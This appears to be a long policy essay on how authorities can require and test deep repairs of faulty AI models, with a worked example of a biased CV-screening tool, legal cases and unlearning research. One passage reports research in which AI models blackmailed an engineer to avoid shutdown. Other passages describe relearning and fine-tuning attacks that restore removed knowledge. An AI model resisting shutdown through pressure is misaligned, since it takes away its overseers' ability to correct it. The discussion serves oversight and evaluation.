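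Meador's test is sensible, but whether it favors deletion depends on the problem. If a company profits from data it had no right to, deleting the model solves the problem and a better privacy policy does not. Deleting a model that produces biased scores removes those scores but leaves the company free to train another model with the same fault, which is presumably why Rite Aid's order also regulates future systems.

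The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs the FTC to review its past orders and seek changes to any that unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025, the agency set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service. According to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), the FTC has moved away from restricting AI tools as such but still pursues companies that deceive people about what their tools do. It recently pursued Workado for advertising an AI text detector as more accurate than its training supported.

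Under this approach, the FTC could still treat a false claim of repair as deceptive. Suppose the screening company from the earlier example told employers that it had removed ethnic bias "at the root" when it had only added a filter. The company would then need evidence for that specific claim. This gives providers a reason to claim less, for example that scores were equal on a stated set of test CVs.

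### Alipay and DeepSeek in South Korea

In January 2025 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that predicted whether a customer had enough money to cover purchases in Apple's App Store. Another company, Kakao Pay, had sent Alipay the data of about 40 million people without proper consent. The regulator said the order would address "the root cause" of the violations, by which it meant the unlawful use of data rather than something inside the model.

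The PIPC's announcement mentions no proof that Alipay must supply or any check on it. Apple had been receiving the scores, so it could have noticed if they kept coming, but not if Alipay had kept a copy of the model. In June 2026, a Seoul court rejected Kakao Pay's challenge to the sanctions against it, Edaily reports, but that case was not about Alipay's model.

The PIPC demanded more from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* reports that an April 2025 order required DeepSeek to delete data it had sent abroad and to undergo follow-up compliance audits. The order concerned user data rather than a model, but an auditor who can examine storage systems and backups is much more likely to find a leftover copy than an official who receives a letter.

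### What a signatory can know

A sworn statement is most useful as proof when it covers acts the signatory can know about. The screening company's chief executive could swear that engineers left certain hiring decisions out of the training data, started from fresh weights and deleted the old copies. If that were false, there would probably be logs, invoices and colleagues' accounts to disprove it.

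The same executive could not know in that way that the model no longer uses ethnicity. Nobody put the penalty into the model deliberately, and nobody can confirm that it is gone by checking a list of files. The executive could only pass on someone's measurements, and so might honestly swear to something false. An authority can therefore reasonably ask for an oath about how the company made the modified model, but it needs separate evidence about what the model has learned.

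### When European law treats a model as anonymous

European data protection authorities instead look at what someone could still get out of the model. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not apply to anonymous information, which is information that nobody can reasonably link to a person. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, explained how this rule applies to trained models.

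The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the idea that a model is anonymous merely because it contains no readable records. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, in a mathematical form from which someone could recover them. A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant:

- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data from the model;
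- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident.

The authority must consider all means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so a filter on names is not enough by itself once outsiders have the weights.

The burden of proof is on the company. The national authority reviews its documentation, which may show how the company limited personal data in training, made people harder to identify, prevented extraction and tested the model against current attacks. Known attacks include membership inference and model inversion, which reconstructs features of the training data from a model's responses. The opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", so two authorities could disagree about the same test results. A finding of anonymity is also not necessarily permanent. If a researcher extracted a real person's address from the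 model, that would immediately show the claim was false, and a better attack could undermine a claim that was reasonable when the company made it.

The opinion also gives companies a strong incentive to claim a deep change, because successful unlearning could save a model from deletion. If a company unlawfully trained a model on personal data, then anonymised the model and can demonstrate that running it no longer involves personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to that operation and that the original breach should not affect it. If the company cannot demonstrate this, the authority may impose corrective measures including a fine, a temporary limit on processing and erasure of the unlawfully used data. Where proportionate, it may order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model itself.

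This standard differs from retraining equivalence because an anonymous model must resist attempts to recover personal data, however it was trained. Of these authorities, the EDPB comes closest to considering internal evidence, because its standard expressly covers information taken directly from the relationships stored in the model. But it does not require probes or any other particular measurement, and a company can argue its case using documents and attacks that try to extract personal data through the model's outputs.

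Later European guidance has added little on how to prove unlearning. According to Europrivacy, a data protection certification scheme, the EDPB has issued guidelines on web scraping that build on the opinion. They recommend recording when each item was collected and validating the data before training, which would at least help a company work out which models were trained on a disputed record. The EDPB was still finishing its general guidelines on anonymisation in spring 2026, Europrivacy reports. According to the 2025 IAPP article, European authorities had until then concentrated on the underlying data rather than the models.

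### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regularly deals with AI that changes while in use. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The maker can then make the planned changes without applying again for each one. In its final guidance of December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

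Suppose a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans performs poorly on images from one make of scanner. The plan might allow the maker to retrain the program on more of those images. The protocol would specify in advance which data the maker may use, how it will test the new version and what results that version must achieve. The maker can release the new version under the plan only if it meets those criteria. The maker does the testing and keeps the records, which FDA inspectors can examine.

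The strength of this arrangement is that the maker commits to a pass mark before it knows the results, so it cannot search afterwards for a test that the new version happens to pass. The evidence still concerns performance, though, and covers only the kinds of scan in the protocol. A plan is also of limited use for a fault nobody foresaw, because the maker is unlikely to have described the repair in advance.

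### Tesla's recall and the crashes that followed

After drivers receive a repair, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, can re-examine whether it worked. Its best-known software case concerns Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, which steers and controls speed but needs an attentive driver. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and found that foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal ones. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update with more warnings and checks on the driver's attention.

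In April 2024 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a new one, a recall query, into whether the update was adequate. It cited crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary tests. In May it told Tesla it knew of 20 such crashes. NHTSA also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. That part of the change was therefore not durable.

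The 20 crashes show that the update did not end the problem. To measure how much it helped, NHTSA would also need to know how far the updated cars had driven with Autopilot on and how often similar cars crashed before the update. Its own vehicle tests and its request for Tesla's data therefore matter as much as the crash count.

Later harm is hard for a company to fake, but it becomes evidence only after people have been harmed, and only if somebody notices. A crash leaves a wreck and often a police report, but a job applicant whom a model marks down usually gets the same rejection as any other unsuccessful applicant. An authority that relied on complaints about the screening model could therefore wait a long time for one.

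## Deciding whether to require a deep change and writing the requirement

An authority that finds a fault in a model can accept any repair that stops the harm, or it can require the provider to change the model itself. Changing the model costs the provider more and is harder to check, so the authority needs a reason to require it. The authority must also word the requirement so that a test can show whether the provider has met it.

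### Reasons to require depth

Finite tests miss cases, and a repair is likely to work best on the cases the provider trained it on. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), researchers taught language models certain facts and then tried to make them forget. Many of the modified models matched a model retrained without the facts when tested on the phrasings used in training. On new paraphrases, they still gave the facts far more probability than a model that had never learned them. The average gap was 2.82 nats (a logarithmic unit), or a factor of about 17. An authority that tested the screening model only on the kinds of CV used in its repair could likewise miss failures on other kinds.

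People who hold a model's weights can also undo a repair. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) describes classifiers that would have scored perfectly on a test of outputs, because they never recognised the class they were meant to forget. The researchers could still fully restore their ability to recognise it.

A known fault may also return at the next update. If the provider trains the new version from the current weights, the training can revive a tendency that the repair only suppressed. But even a perfect deep repair is lost if the screening company replaces the underlying language model with a newer one. An authority that worries about future versions should order the company to repeat the tests after each update, whatever kind of repair it makes.

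### Reasons to accept a shallower repair

The law mostly protects people from outcomes, such as a low score. A representation of ethnicity inside the model does not harm an applicant if it never affects a score. Bogen and colleagues warn against confusing a model with its outputs, or the outputs with their use. Their example is software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, where the model, the scores it gives to a population and a magistrate's bail decisions are separate. Likewise, a deep repair of the screening model would not stop recruiters from passing over the same applicants when making their own decisions.

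Removing information does not guarantee the right outcome either. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without one person's records. A user types in that person's address and other public details, and the model combines them with what it learned about similar people to reveal the person's health status.

According to Bogen and colleagues, whether suppression is enough may also depend on what it takes to bring out the unwanted material, such as an unusual and hostile request. Most job applicants send ordinary CVs and are not trying to defeat a safeguard, so a filter is easier to justify in hiring than in a chatbot that people attack. The filter still has to be reliable. If it compares each CV's score with the score the CV gets when its language line is removed, it would miss a penalty triggered by volunteering at a temple. It would also hold back the scores of interpreters, whose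 languages ought to count.

Rules that prescribe a method tend to become outdated. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* found that methods based on a training loss mostly suppressed the phrasings they had trained on, and 77–87% of the resulting models failed the test with new paraphrases. Methods that edited the weights more directly forgot more broadly but damaged other knowledge. A rule that required either kind of method would have locked in its weakness. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European think tank, advises the AI Office against rigid criteria that could soon fall behind the technology. Companies with an obvious interest in flexible rules, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gave support or input to the series it appeared in, but the advice seems right on this point. An authority can follow it and still require a deep change by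 naming a property, such as durability, and letting the provider choose the method.

### When depth is worth requiring

Who has access to the weights matters most, because it determines whether a shallow repair stays in place. Requiring breadth is usually enough when only the provider can alter the model. An authority should also require durability if employers train their own copies, and probably internal change if the weights are public.

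The more severe the harm, the less of the fault an authority can tolerate. An occasional scoring error of one point is minor, but a single working recipe for a poison could be catastrophic. A repair for a danger like that has to hold against people trying to get around it.

Some harms are also easier to reverse than others. A company can rescore a job application while the employer still has the CV and the vacancy is open, but nobody can take back a home address that a model has revealed. Still, hiring errors often become permanent because rejected applicants seldom learn why they failed.

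The screening model is therefore an intermediate case. If only the company runs it, a well-tested filter may be enough, at least for a while. An internal change is worth demanding if the company claims to have made one, or if applications vary too much for any test set to represent them. The authority can also order a filter within days and a deeper repair by a later deadline, which protects applicants from the fault while the company works on the model.

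### Measuring how much a model has changed

EU institutions have worked on the related question of when a modified general-purpose model legally becomes a new model. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues propose two ways to directly compare the behaviour of the original and modified models.

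One compares capability profiles. Each model gets a level in four broad cognitive domains, and the assessor adds up the differences:

$$d_1(C_o, C_a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |C_{o,i} - C_{a,i}|$$

Here $C_{o,i}$ is the original model's level in domain $i$ and $C_{a,i}$ is the altered model's. If one update raises a level by 0.3 and the next raises it by 0.2, the distances sum to 0.5, which is also the distance between the first and last versions. This makes the measure convenient for a series of updates, but the sum no longer equals the direct distance if a later update reverses an earlier one.

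The other method compares individual answers. Both models take a multiple-choice test, and a formula called CAPA (chance adjusted probability agreement) measures how much more they agree than two unrelated models would:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected by chance between models of the same accuracy. Suppose each model is certain of every answer and gets 80% of four-option questions right. Unrelated models would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ of the questions, or about 65%. If the original and modified models agree on 90%, CAPA is about 0.71, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

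Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles, because general-purpose models do many kinds of task and a profile captures broad changes. Individual answers are probably more useful for judging a repair. A model that stops penalising applicants for their ethnicity is as capable as before, so its profile may not change. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's propensities can change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave measuring propensities to future work. Individual answers are sensitive to narrow changes and can show where a change occurred. After a good repair of the screening model, scores should change for CVs with ethnic clues and stay about the same for the rest.

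Extensive testing is slow, so the study also considers proxies, such as the money, computing power and data that a provider used to make a change. Researchers would first have to calibrate a proxy by applying one kind of change at different strengths to several models and checking whether the proxy predicts how far the models' capability profiles shift. They would also have to account for the direction of the change, since removing a skill is much easier than adding one. Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for any of these measures, because they regard that as a policy decision.

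Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly, but calls the criterion indicative and says its approach may change. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the guidelines are not legally binding and that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances. CERRE was still citing the July 2025 version of the guidelines in June 2026.

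The threshold is of almost no use for judging a repair. It applies only to downstream companies, as the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out, so a provider that retrains its own model never creates a new model under this rule. A screening company that builds on another company's model falls within the rule but would hardly ever reach the threshold. Suppose the original training covered 10 trillion words and the repair used 10 million. For a given model, computing power grows roughly in proportion to the amount of training data, so the repair took about a millionth of the original computing power. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), compliance professionals who advise or run businesses that use AI, object in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that the threshold may miss modifications that use little computing power but substantially change a model's behaviour and risks. They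 add that modifiers may struggle to estimate the computing power at all.

### Why a large change may be a poor repair

A small intervention can be enough, as with the activation edit that reduced hiring bias in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. Pacchiardi and colleagues would not count such an edit as a change to the model, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

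A large intervention can also leave a fault in place. *Suppression or Deletion* reports that even models retrained without the unwanted class kept representations from their pre-training, and the researchers could restore much of the ability to recognise that class. Retraining the screening model on clean hiring decisions might leave the associations it had learned from ordinary text. Even retraining from scratch does not guarantee that the fault is gone. Bogen and colleagues discuss CommonCanvas, an image model that can still generate pictures of Mickey Mouse, although the only pictures of him in its training data came from people's personal photographs.

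A provider's statement that it altered 40% of the weights, or spent three months retraining the model, is useful mainly as a record of the work done. An assessor still has to test whether the fault is gone.

### Substantial modification and small updates

CERRE begins its analysis with a case close to the screening example. A retailer buys a high-risk tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs, and later has it evaluate existing staff for promotion and analyse video recordings. If nobody planned for these changes in the original assessment, CERRE thinks they are probably a substantial modification, which would require a new one. It then describes four less obvious changes:

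- The retailer uses the tool for all its job openings.
- It regularly retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications.
- It adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version.

CERRE leaves these cases open but suggests basing guidance on whether a change adds risky new functions or significantly affects performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. Its list of relevant changes includes fine-tuning and unlearning, but also new filters and revised system prompts, so depth does not determine whether a change is relevant.

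Under these criteria, a successful repair of a biased model could be a substantial modification, because it significantly changes the model's bias. EU product guidance cited by CERRE treats software repairs as maintenance if they do not affect compliance, but a repair that ends a breach does affect it. A provider can reduce the uncertainty by describing likely repairs in its first assessment. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on substantial modification among the guidance the Commission planned for 2026, but CERRE still described them as forthcoming in June 2026. The Commission should explain in these guidelines how to treat repairs, because otherwise providers have a reason to keep repairs small.

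Small updates can also add up. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether a series of updates, none of them substantial alone, has become substantial in total, and that it weigh this against the extra work for companies. An order to repair a model can miss this buildup if it compares each version only with the one before. If the order allows the gap between ethnic groups to grow by 0.2 points per update, the gap could be two points larger after ten updates without the company ever breaking the order. The limits should therefore stay fixed from one version to the next.

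### What a testable requirement contains

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, turn a claim of unlearning into conditions that an assessor can test. In simplified notation, a modified model passes only if

$$V \le \epsilon, \qquad Q \ge \eta, \qquad D \le \kappa.$$

$V$ is the remaining influence of what the provider was supposed to remove, $Q$ is the quality of the functions it was supposed to keep, and $D$ is the amount of unintended change elsewhere. The assessor sets the limits ε, η and κ before judging the result. All three conditions must hold for every route by which the unwanted influence could return, and for every kind of access or attack and every test date in the test plan. If a test is missing, the claim is unsupported. The scheme was designed for removing information, but it also suits the screening model if $V$ is the difference in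 score between equally qualified applicants.

An authority has to define the fault precisely in its order. "Ethnic bias" is too vague because it doesn't specify which groups and clues count, or when a difference in score is justified. The authority should also state which of the four properties of depth it requires.

The provider must keep the original model, along with its instructions and filters, as a baseline. A test that finds no penalty in the modified model is weak evidence of a repair unless the same test finds the penalty in the original, because the test may be unable to detect it.

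The range of situations should include some that the provider did not use in the repair. It should also cover the whole system, because Xu and colleagues note that databases, caches and stored memories can reintroduce what was removed from a model. If the screening tool looks up similar past applications and shows the model their scores as examples, those scores could bring back the old penalty.

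Some residue is unavoidable, because a model may score the same CV slightly differently on two occasions and any test has a margin of error. Limits that look reasonable can also be nearly impossible to meet. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, only 3 of 820 modified models met a fixed three-part standard, which the paper attributes to the standard rather than to the methods. An authority should test its limits on a model without the fault before imposing them. It should also check more than averages, because a two-point penalty for bricklayers and a two-point bonus for lawyers could cancel out.

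Both sides should agree on the test procedure and the limits in advance, as makers of medical devices do under the FDA's change control plans. The CVs should stay secret until the test, because the provider might otherwise repair only those.

The order's durability requirement should also specify the training that a repair must survive, because no provider can honestly promise that a repair will survive all future training. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can guarantee in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon.

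Finally, the order should limit damage to other functions. Bogen and colleagues warn that removing chosen facts can change a model's answers to questions that seem unrelated, and a company could close the gap between groups by scoring everyone badly. Damage can also spread beyond the model. In a hospital example from CERRE, an update to a program that estimates surgical risk disrupts two unchanged programs that rely on its estimates. An employer that shortlists everyone with a score above 70 could have the same problem if the repair shifts all the scores.

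### A weak and a strong order for the screening company

A weak order might read:

> The provider shall remove the ethnic bias from its model at the root and demonstrate by appropriate technical means that it has done so.

The company could add a filter, run a hundred CVs of its own choosing and truthfully report that it found no bias. The authority might disagree, but little in the order would support its objection.

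A strong order is longer:

1. **Fault.** The model gives lower scores to applications whose names, languages, activities or volunteering suggest certain ethnicities, which an annex lists, than to equally qualified applications without those clues. A language counts as a qualification if the job requires it.
2. **Depth.** The repair must have breadth, durability and internal change. The model may still recognise ethnicity, but must not use it to compute a score.
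3. **Baseline.** The provider keeps complete working copies of the original and modified systems, including the weights, instructions, filters and stored data, until the authority releases it from this duty in writing.
4. **Range.** The assessor tests 10,000 pairs of CVs from 40 occupations, including ten that the provider did not use in the repair. It tests the model without filters and then the complete system.
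5. **Residue.** The average difference within pairs is at most 0.5 points in either direction, and at most 1.5 points in any one occupation. The whole margin of error must lie within these limits.
6. **Durability.** The same limits apply after the assessor fine-tunes copies of the modified model on 200 and on 2,000 hiring decisions that contain no ethnic gap. They also apply after every update for two years.
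7. **Internal change.** The assessor exchanges the internal representation of ethnicity between paired CVs. In the original model this must shift the scores measurably, and in the modified model by no more than 0.5 points on average.
8. **Procedure.** Both sides sign the detailed test plan before the provider submits the modified model. The assessor then writes new CVs, and does so again for any later attempt. An incomplete test does not count as a pass.
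9. **Damage.** For CVs without ethnic clues, at least 95% of scores stay within three points of the original scores. The share of these applicants scoring above 70 changes by no more than one percentage point, and no new gap of more than 0.5 points appears by sex, age or disability.

The numbers are examples, and a real authority would base them on trial runs. The decisions in the sixth clause must contain no ethnic gap, because biased decisions could teach the penalty even to a model that never had it. The test would then measure new learning instead of how durable the repair is.

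The seventh clause is the hardest to justify, because it requires access to the model's internals and a reliable way to find the representation of ethnicity. An authority without these could drop that clause and the reference to internal change in the second clause. The rest of the order would still cover breadth and durability, but complying with it would not prove the company's claim that the underlying cause is gone.

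## Testing the change from outside the model

An assessor can learn a lot about a repair from the model's outputs alone, by sending in CVs or questions and reading the responses. Testing the model as the provider submitted it gives evidence of how broad the repair is, while training a copy further and then testing it gives evidence of how durable the repair is. Both tests are better at exposing a bad repair than at confirming a good one.

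### Situations that the repair did not train on

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested language models in fictional ethical dilemmas. Models from across the industry sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would stop this in Claude. Training older Claude models on similar dilemmas improved their scores on the test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice is quite unlike facing a dilemma oneself. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why) and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

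An assessor who had only the original test would have seen an improvement either way. The separate audits exposed the narrow repair, so an assessor needs something equivalent.

Anthropic considers the problem unsolved. Jack Lindsey wrote in the company's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The admission is more credible because Anthropic has a commercial reason to claim the opposite.

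Training records can't show how broad a repair is either. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about their intended values and behaviour, between pre-training and the usual alignment training. Models given different documents could end up with different values after identical alignment training. A repair that worked on one version of the screening model might therefore generalise differently on the next, even if the provider repeats it exactly.

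An assessor can test the screening model on cases that differ increasingly from the repair data. New CVs from the same occupations are the easiest test, and new occupations are harder. A new type of clue, such as volunteering at a temple when the repair dealt only with languages, is harder still. The assessor can also change the task by asking the model to summarise an applicant's strengths or choose between two applicants. If the gap has disappeared from the scores but remains in the summaries, the training probably changed little beyond how the model scores.

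### Wording, language and setting

*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* found that rewording a question can bring out facts that a model seemed to have forgotten. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unlearning That Lasts* with 100 questions on five historical topics, including the Cod Wars and the Salem witch trials. They asked each question in 15 other wordings, then again with three unrelated questions and answers in front. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model got it wrong every time. This raised the measured share of surviving facts by up to 43% compared with asking each question once.

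How the answers are scored also matters. ROUGE-L, a common automatic score, measures how many words two texts share in the same order. If the right answer is "The capital of France is Paris", the wrong answer "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83, while the correct "Of France, Paris is the capital" scores only 0.17. Singh and colleagues instead used another language model to judge the answers, and six people who checked its judgments largely agreed with them.

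Counting the worst result works well for facts that are hard to guess, but it needs care with scores. Suppose the gap within a pair of CVs varies at random with a standard deviation of one point. Even in a perfectly fair model, the largest of 16 independent gaps will average about 1.8 points. An assessor using worst cases should first run the same procedure on pairs that differ in something harmless, such as font, and measure the worst gap.

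Other languages are a likely weak spot. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, looked at the weight changes a small Llama model would need to forget that Paris is the capital of France. They compared these with the changes needed for the same sentence in translation. The overlap was about half for German and Spanish but weak for Russian and, more surprisingly, Portuguese. They did not go on to unlearn the fact, so this is only a hint. Still, a repair made with English CVs may do less for Portuguese ones, so a tool sold across the EU needs testing in every language employers use it in.

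Test cases also tend to be shorter and tidier than real ones. Singh and colleagues used single questions and left longer conversations to later work. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, realistic details about the employer were enough to make the anti-bias prompts fail. The assessor should therefore give the screening model what it would get in use: the vacancy notice, the employer's hiring policy, the cover letter and the whole CV.

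The assessor should also read the whole output, because training may mainly affect its beginning. In 2024, Qi and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training acted mainly on the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer. A model that began with a refusal kept refusing, but one that had already started a bad answer tended to continue it. When they trained models to return to a refusal partway through a bad answer, the models became more resistant to several known attacks. Research on unlearning has since looked for shallow changes inside the model as well as at the start of its answers. A score from 1 to 100 has hardly any later part to check, but if the tool also writes out its reasons, the assessor should check those.

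### How a relearning test works

A relearning test checks the kind of durability that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have promised. The assessor needs either the weights or a service through which customers can fine-tune the model. A careful test goes like this:

1. The assessor chooses the retraining data, the number of training steps and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights.
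2. The assessor measures how much of the removed knowledge or behaviour the modified model still shows.
3. The assessor retrains a copy and repeats the measurement at several points along the way.
4. The original model goes through the same retraining, and so does a model that never learned the unwanted material, if one exists.
5. The assessor compares the curves. If the modified model quickly catches up with the original, the repair mostly hid the material. If it improves no faster than the model that never learned it, the test has found nothing left to recover.

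Retraining complicates the test because it also teaches the model new facts. If the retraining data give the date of a battle, a model that states the date afterwards may have learned it during retraining.

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger dealt with this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) by retraining on some of the removed facts and testing on the others. Xiao, Xu and colleagues use the same design in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), unlearning all the facts, retraining on 80% of them and testing on the remaining 20%. The two groups of facts must be as unrelated as possible. Dates of unrelated events are suitable because knowing one doesn't help with another. If the model then recalls the withheld facts, the retraining cannot have supplied them. Xiao and colleagues report that Deeb and Roger found recovery rates above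 88% for leading unlearning methods.

An assessor can go further and retrain the model on material unrelated to the removed facts. Singh and colleagues did this with 200 general-knowledge questions. GradDiff, a common removal method, had cut the share of surviving facts to 2%, but 600 steps of this training raised it to 51%. An employer that fine-tunes the screening model on its own job descriptions could unintentionally bring back an old penalty in the same way, probably without noticing.

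Besides training a model, companies often round its weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which rounding alone recovered knowledge. Adding a rounded copy to the test takes little effort.

### Three, eight and nine out of sixty

Singh and colleagues also propose their own unlearning method, JensUn. It trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions about the unwanted facts while keeping its other outputs close to the original model's. Under their strict marking, the original model got 76 of the 100 facts right and the JensUn model got none. They then retrained the JensUn model on the questions from two of the five topics and tested it on the 60 questions from the other three. It got 3 right after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000.

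Nine out of 60 is 15%. If the original model knew all five topics about equally well, it would have answered about 46 of these questions, so roughly a fifth of the lost knowledge returned. This is a good result compared with GradDiff's, but with only 60 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the 15% figure runs from about 8% to 26%, even if the questions are independent.

The result also depends on when the test stops. An assessor who stopped at 200 steps would have reported 5%. Most of the recovery came between 200 and 600 steps, and the next 400 added only one answer. A provider that reports a relearning result should therefore show the whole recovery curve.

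Llama learned the facts in pre-training, so the experiment had no model without that knowledge for comparison. A few of the nine answers could be lucky guesses, since the model had just practised 40 questions in the same style. Singh and colleagues chose names, dates and places to make guessing hard, so lucky guesses probably explain little of the recovery.

Another of their comparisons is the best argument for running relearning tests. They made one JensUn model with 200 steps of unlearning and another with 400. Before retraining, one model retained 0% of the facts and the other 1%, so questions alone could not have told them apart. After retraining on related topics, the 200-step model recovered 23% of the facts and the 400-step model recovered 3%. The largest model they tested had 8 billion weights, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models have.

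### Private data in the Enron emails

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, compared 19 unlearning methods on private details in emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. They tried to extract the details from each model by asking directly, then by putting a few example questions and answers before the request, and finally by fine-tuning the model on 50 examples. The table gives the share of details that a Llama model with 3 billion weights revealed, for three of the methods and two comparison models.

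| Model | Direct question | Examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% |
| Trained without the emails | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% |
| DPO (trains the model to prefer a different answer) | 0% | 30.6% | 66.0% |
| NPO (trains the model away from the true answer) | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% |
| RMU (pushes activations towards a random pattern) | 0% | 0% | 18.3% |

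Chen and colleagues stress the gap between the first and last columns, which exceeds 50 percentage points for 15 of the 19 methods, and take it as a sign of shallow forgetting. The gap alone is a poor measure, though, because even the original model, which had not been made to forget anything, has a gap of 46 points. Fine-tuning evidently also teaches a model how to answer this kind of question. Some of the 15 methods also failed the direct test, since they still left around 12% of the details exposed.

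A better comparison is between the last column and the two models at the top, and it supports most of the criticism. After fine-tuning, DPO and NPO end up close to the original model, and RMU ends up close to the model that never saw the emails. But RMU also lowered the score on ordinary questions from about 27 to 8. DPO failed even without fine-tuning, revealing as much as the original when the prompt included a few examples.

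The fine-tuning test hardly worked when Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2-Large, an older model. The original model produced 46.7% of the details, and the model trained without the emails produced 42.1%, presumably because it had learned how to build a work email address from a person's name. A modified model that scored 40% on this test could have forgotten everything or almost nothing. An assessor should run both comparison models first and drop the test if they score about the same.

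### Why removed knowledge comes back

Chen and colleagues found that most methods mainly change the model's last layers and leave the details in the earlier ones. Two other papers from 2026 look at directions instead of layers.

One can picture the activations in one layer as a point in a space with thousands of directions. As the input changes, the point moves a great deal along a few dominant directions and only slightly along the many others, which Xiao and colleagues call minor components. They found that unlearning mostly shifts the dominant directions and that retraining shifts them back, often by more than 90%. The minor ones recover much less. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive the share of the change in direction $k$ that retraining reverses:

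$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. Suppose retraining undoes 90% of the change along a dominant direction in 10 steps. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, 10 steps would undo about 2% of the change, and undoing 90% would take 1,000 steps.

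Sondej and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis and gave another reason to avoid making the change in the dominant directions. Those directions carry content that dangerous and harmless texts share, including broad terms like "virus" and "RNA" and even words like "the". Unlearning there damages the model's general abilities, and an attacker's retraining also has much of its effect there. Within the directions they analysed, the top 50 received 34% of the attacker's weight change and 33–41% of the change made by four older unlearning methods. Their method, RepSelect, dampens the dominant directions before it changes the weights, and about 6% of its change fell in those directions.

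Both papers support the explanation with methods based on it. Xiao and colleagues kept unlearning out of the dominant directions and tested the model on multiple-choice questions about hacking, where guessing gives about 25%. After retraining, accuracy was 31.6%, compared with 37.2% for the same method without this step. Blocking the same number of middling or random directions instead gave about 37%, so the choice of directions matters. Adding the step to RMU lowered accuracy after retraining only from 54.6% to 53.9%. The large gains came when Xiao and colleagues combined it with an earlier technique by Sondej and Yang, so the two explanations are not entirely independent. Neither rules out the explanation based on layers.

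If the formula is roughly right, retraining undoes a repair in the minor directions, but slowly. Xiao and colleagues argue, however, that retraining signals along those directions tend to cancel out, so some of the change may survive even very long training. Until someone tests that on large models, it is safer to say that a repair survived a stated amount of retraining than to call it permanent.

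### Tendencies are harder to test than facts

The screening model's fault is a tendency, but most relearning research concerns facts. *RepSelect* covers both, but its results are much better for facts. For dangerous biology, Sondej and colleagues measured the average probability that a Llama model gave to each token of the right answer. RepSelect reduced this from 0.160 to 0.017, and retraining raised it only to 0.033. For harmful answers about animals, RepSelect reduced the figure from 0.156 to 0.128, and retraining raised it to 0.178, above the original model's level.

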